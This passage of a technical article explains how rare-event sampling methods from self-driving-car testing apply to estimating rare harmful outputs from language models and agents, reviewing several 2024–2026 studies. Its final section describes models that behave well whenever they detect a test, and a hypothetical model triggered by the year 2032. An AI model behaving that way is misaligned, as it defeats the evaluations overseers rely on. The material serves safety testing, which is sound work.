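Less severe crashes provide more data. Manufacturers must also report collisions that cause an injury needing medical assistance, set off an airbag or do more than a certain amount of damage. Suppose the simulator predicts ten of these in a year. Any count from 4 to 17 would be consistent with that prediction at the 95% level, even if the prediction had no error. If the true rate were twice the predicted one, the count would fall in this range about 30% of the time. If the simulator predicted 100 collisions, a true rate twice as high would be unmistakable.

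The comparison is fair only if the simulation counts the same kinds of collision as the fleet data, on the same roads and with the same software version. The tester may also need a separate proposal for these milder collisions. Agreement would be evidence that the simulator models common collisions accurately, but the predicted death rate would still depend on rarer events that the fleet may not yet have encountered.

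## Applying the method to language models and AI agents

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. People use these models so much that even very rare failures matter. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of over 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that volume, a failure that occurs in one in a million messages would happen about 2,500 times a day.

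The driving studies relied on a stated input distribution, a graded failure score, a proposal with a computable density, and a fast, faithful simulator. Language models provide exact densities, which is unusual. The other three are harder to obtain, especially for agents, which are models that act through tools such as a web browser or a command line.

### Random prompts and random replies

A model's behaviour can vary because users send different prompts x, or because the model draws its reply y at random. If the model always chooses its highest-scoring token, only the prompt is random, and the weight is p(x)/q(x), as for a driving test. If the prompt is fixed and the reply is random, the weight is

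w(y) = ∏ p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1}) / q(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1}),

with one factor per token. When both are random, the tester multiplies the two weights.

A language model computes every p in the second formula to generate text. If the proposal q is a second language model, the tester can therefore compute the weight of any reply exactly. For a single reply, the tester runs the real system, so there is no simulator to validate. But p must reflect the settings used in deployment, such as the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens. If the proposal excludes unlikely tokens that the deployed model can still produce, it breaks the support condition.

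A prompt has no such built-in probability. Someone has to state how often users will ask each question, and in which words.

### The cost of long replies

The weight is a product over tokens, so small differences between q and the zero-variance proposal add up. The divergence D for a whole reply is the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over failing replies. If the average is 0.05 nats (units of natural logarithm) per token, a 400-token reply has D = 20 nats. The tester then needs about exp(20), or 5 × 10⁸, samples by the sample-size rule of Chatterjee and Diaconis. Naive Monte Carlo would need no more samples than this for any failure more common than about two in a billion.

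For about 1,000 samples to be enough, D can be at most about 7 nats, or 0.017 nats per token. A 50-token reply at the original 0.05 nats per token has D = 2.5 nats and needs only about a dozen samples, so success on short texts is weak evidence that the method will work on long ones.

One remedy is to sample the first few tokens from the proposal and the rest from the original model, so that each later token contributes a factor of exactly 1 to the importance weight. This works if the opening of a reply largely determines whether it fails, but less well if the failure depends on a choice near the end.

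### Sampling over prompts

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied transformers, the type of network behind most language models, with one, two and four layers. The rare event was that the model gave a particular token the highest score as the next token. They defined eight distributions of random input text, such as strings of hexadecimal characters. To estimate the true probabilities, they ran each model on 2³², or about 4.3 billion, random inputs per distribution. An event with probability 10⁻⁹ happens about four times in that many runs, so the estimate of its probability has a relative standard error of almost 50%.

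They compared two importance-sampling methods with two kinds of extrapolation:

- The first importance-sampling method tilts the distribution of each input token separately, using gradients to favour tokens that raise the target's score.
- The second takes a random walk through whole inputs, favouring those that give the target a high score.
- One extrapolation method fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, and reads the probability from its tail.
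- The other splits the network's internal activations into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs, which turns n real activations into n² artificial ones.

Importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolation, and both did better than naive Monte Carlo. However, the measure of accuracy,

P_F/P̂ − log(P_F/P̂) − 1,

is infinite when the estimate P̂ is zero. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a fitted formula, ax^c + b, before scoring them. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that fitting this formula requires the true probabilities, which a tester would not have.

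They repeated the comparison on the same models with a measure that stays finite when an estimate is zero. Both importance-sampling methods often found no input that produced the rarest tokens and so returned zero. The recombination method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, most of all for the rarest tokens. Their own method, which applies a form of splitting to the activations, was less biased, but its errors varied more from token to token.

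The best method depended on how errors were penalized. Splitting usually did better than recombination when overestimates and underestimates carried roughly equal penalties. When underestimates carried a much larger penalty, recombination did best because it tended to overestimate. Splitting is also biased, because it samples from a distribution fitted to the activations rather than from the real one.

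### Sampling over replies

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a model's reply to a fixed prompt would be harmful. They tested five chat models with about 1 to 14 billion parameters on 313 harmful requests. When each model gave its most likely reply, between 0.3% and 16.6% of requests produced a harmful reply. After 10,000 random replies per request, between 17.9% and 99.5% of requests had produced at least one harmful reply.

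The proposals are less safe versions of the same model, mixed with the original. Their settings were chosen with the cross-entropy objective, using a tenth of the requests, and one proposal was then used for all the requests. The estimates generally matched those from naive Monte Carlo while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities around 10⁻⁴.

This comparison cannot verify probabilities far below 10⁻⁴. The reference estimates used 10,000 samples, so a reference value of 10⁻⁴ rests on one harmful reply, and the comparison excluded requests that had none. Some reported probabilities are far lower, down to 5 × 10⁻¹².

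In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) chose events whose probabilities they could check. In most cases, the event was that a given token appeared somewhere in a reply of 10 to 50 tokens. The model computes that token's probability at every step. Adding up these probabilities until the token first appears gives a useful estimate, even from replies that never contain it. For the rarest events, with probabilities around 10⁻⁹, the reference values had relative standard errors of about 1%.

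In this method, the proposal distribution comes from a copy of the model with slightly altered weights. Training rewards the copy for making the target token more likely at each step and penalises it for departing from the original model's token probabilities. The penalty grows when the effective sample size falls below a chosen level. Training needs no examples of the event, and the final estimate uses fresh replies.

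The next table shows results for GPT-2 Small, which has about 120 million parameters. Each sample count is the number needed for 95% of repeated estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true value.

| Event | Probability | Naive samples | Samples from the learned proposal | Reduction in computation, including training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token, 50-token reply | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 92 million | 1,100 | 949 times |
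| One token, 10-token reply | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 87 million | 349 | 1,750 times |
| Three tokens in order, 10-token reply | 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 times |
| Three tokens in any order, 10-token reply | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11 times |
| Three common tokens in any order, 10-token reply | 0.0066 | 455 | 256 | none (146 times more) |

Events that require three tokens in any order are harder to estimate because the proposal has to cover every ordering. On Gemma-2, which has about 2.6 billion parameters, single-token events in 10-token replies took 1,445 samples, about four times as many as on GPT-2. A factor of ten is also a looser standard than the 10% relative standard error used for driving.

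The cross-entropy method did badly in this study. The weighted version either failed to make the event common enough or produced it in only a few ways. The main comparison used the unweighted version, which is designed for optimisation, and let it adjust only a short list of parameters. On 50-token replies it gave no measurable gain over naive Monte Carlo. This is a weak baseline, so the study does not show how well a better cross-entropy proposal would do.

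*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses a Markov chain that repeatedly changes a reply and favours changes that raise a score. In conference slides on it, Dorman (2026) reports a 10⁸-fold improvement over direct sampling. But when Yang and colleagues ran the method on their token events, with somewhat more computation than their own method used, it produced no hits for events with probability below about 10⁻⁵. They suggest that small changes to a reply rarely lead from one isolated group of failures to another.

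Liu and colleagues split replies as the model writes them, so they need no proposal. Suppose 100 partial replies each have weight 0.01, and five of them look likely to end in failure. The method resamples each group to 50 copies, so copies of the likely failures have weight 0.001 each and the others 0.019. The model then continues all of them as usual. The estimate is unbiased however the tester forms the groups, and no token-by-token ratios accumulate. If the tester later changes the definition of failure, the same replies still give an unbiased estimate. But poor grouping increases the variance, and the extra copies don't help with a kind of failure that looks harmless until its last few words.

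### Which prompts, and what counts as failure

Angell and colleagues had another language model reword each harmful request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful reply was 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ for the original wording and 0.19 for the worst rewording. If only one user in a thousand chose that rewording, the average over users would be about 200 times the original estimate. A precise estimate for one prompt is therefore a poor guide to the failure rate in use.

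One proposal is to estimate the failure probabilities of many prompts and use them to forecast the worst case among new prompts. If F(τ) is the share of prompts whose failure probability is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. In one test, estimates from 30% of a collection of reworded requests predicted the failure probabilities of the other 70% well. Both groups were random samples from the same collection, so the test does not show how well the forecast works when real users ask different things.

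Another model, the judge, usually decides whether a reply is harmful, and importance sampling cannot correct the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, a true failure rate of one in a million will look about a hundred times higher.

A yes-or-no judgement also gives the search no measure of how close a safe run came to failure. Yang and colleagues discuss an agent that deletes important data. The ideal score for an unfinished run would be its probability of ending in deletion, but at the start of the run that probability is P_F, the quantity being estimated. Learning the score from ordinary runs would require many examples of the failure. They suggest guiding the search by a step that must precede the failure, such as issuing a delete command, and keeping the exact definition of failure for the final count. A guide that also favours some safe runs does little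 harm, but if it ignores one way of losing data, the proposal distribution may make that kind of failure too rare to appear in the sample.

### A traffic model for agents

For an agent, the equivalent of background traffic is everything it responds to: the people who give it tasks, the files and web pages it reads, and the results its tools return. Angell and colleagues propose a simulated user for conversations with several turns. If the tester changes only the agent's own choices, the terms for the user and the tools cancel, leaving a weight equal to the product of the ratios for the agent's replies. The tester then needs to sample realistic responses from the environment but doesn't need their densities. But to make rare tool errors more common in testing, the tester has to know how often they occur in use.

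This cancellation makes the weight computable, but it may still be large. If an agent writes 50,000 tokens during a task, a total divergence of 7 nats allows an average of only 0.00014 nats per token. A practical proposal would probably have to alter a few decisions and leave almost every token alone, as the Michigan studies did with traffic. That requires recognising the critical decisions in advance. For models that reason before answering, the weight must also include the reasoning tokens.

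The test environment must also closely resemble the agent's real one. Tests need simulations because an agent can't be allowed to delete real data, but a simulated company network or mailbox may lack the details that lead to mistakes. Angell and colleagues limited their experiments to single replies from models that do not write out reasoning first. Yang and colleagues were motivated by agents, but tested the appearance of tokens and a simple profanity score. Their results support using learned proposals for short replies, but not yet for whole tasks.

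*Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts* suggests a way to avoid importance weights. The tester interpolates between the model and a version that fails more often, measures failure rates for the interpolated models that fail often, and extrapolates back to the original. This could apply to any pass-or-fail evaluation, including multi-turn ones. But the extrapolation relies on an empirical fit between failure rate and interpolation that may not hold elsewhere. Unlike an importance-sampling estimate, it can also remain wrong however many runs the tester adds.

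### Models that recognise a test, and adversaries

Suppose a model causes harm only when nothing suggests that it is being tested. If every simulated task contains some sign of the simulation, the harmful conditions have probability zero under the tester's distribution p. The true failure rate in the simulation is then zero, and no choice of proposal or weights can recover the failure rate in deployment.

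*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Convincing evidence of that date would be extremely rare in ordinary test inputs but common once the year arrived. A proposal distribution could make such inputs more frequent only if the tester or the search discovered that the date mattered. Hilton therefore considers methods that examine a model's internals more promising than black-box testing.

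A method that analyzes a model's computation could in principle estimate the probability of a failure without ever producing one. Wu and Hilton support this with an example from cryptography. The hash function SHA-256 turns any input into 256 bits that look random, so we can infer that a random input produces one particular output with a probability of about 2⁻²⁵⁶. Because nobody knows how to find such an input, importance sampling would return zero. So far, the evidence for methods that analyze the computation comes from very small models, where they avoided estimates of zero but were biased in other ways.

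When an attacker chooses the prompts, there is no fixed input distribution. A failure with probability 10⁻⁹ under ordinary prompts may be almost certain under a prompt designed to cause it, so the tester needs to know whether such a prompt exists, which is a task for falsification. Estimating the probability of a harmful reply is still useful for a known attack, because the attacker can repeat it. If that probability is 10⁻⁴, there is a 63% chance of at least one harmful reply in 10,000 attempts. The tester could also treat the prompts from one automated attack method as the input distribution, but the estimate would apply only to that method, and attackers would change their prompts after the developer blocked it.
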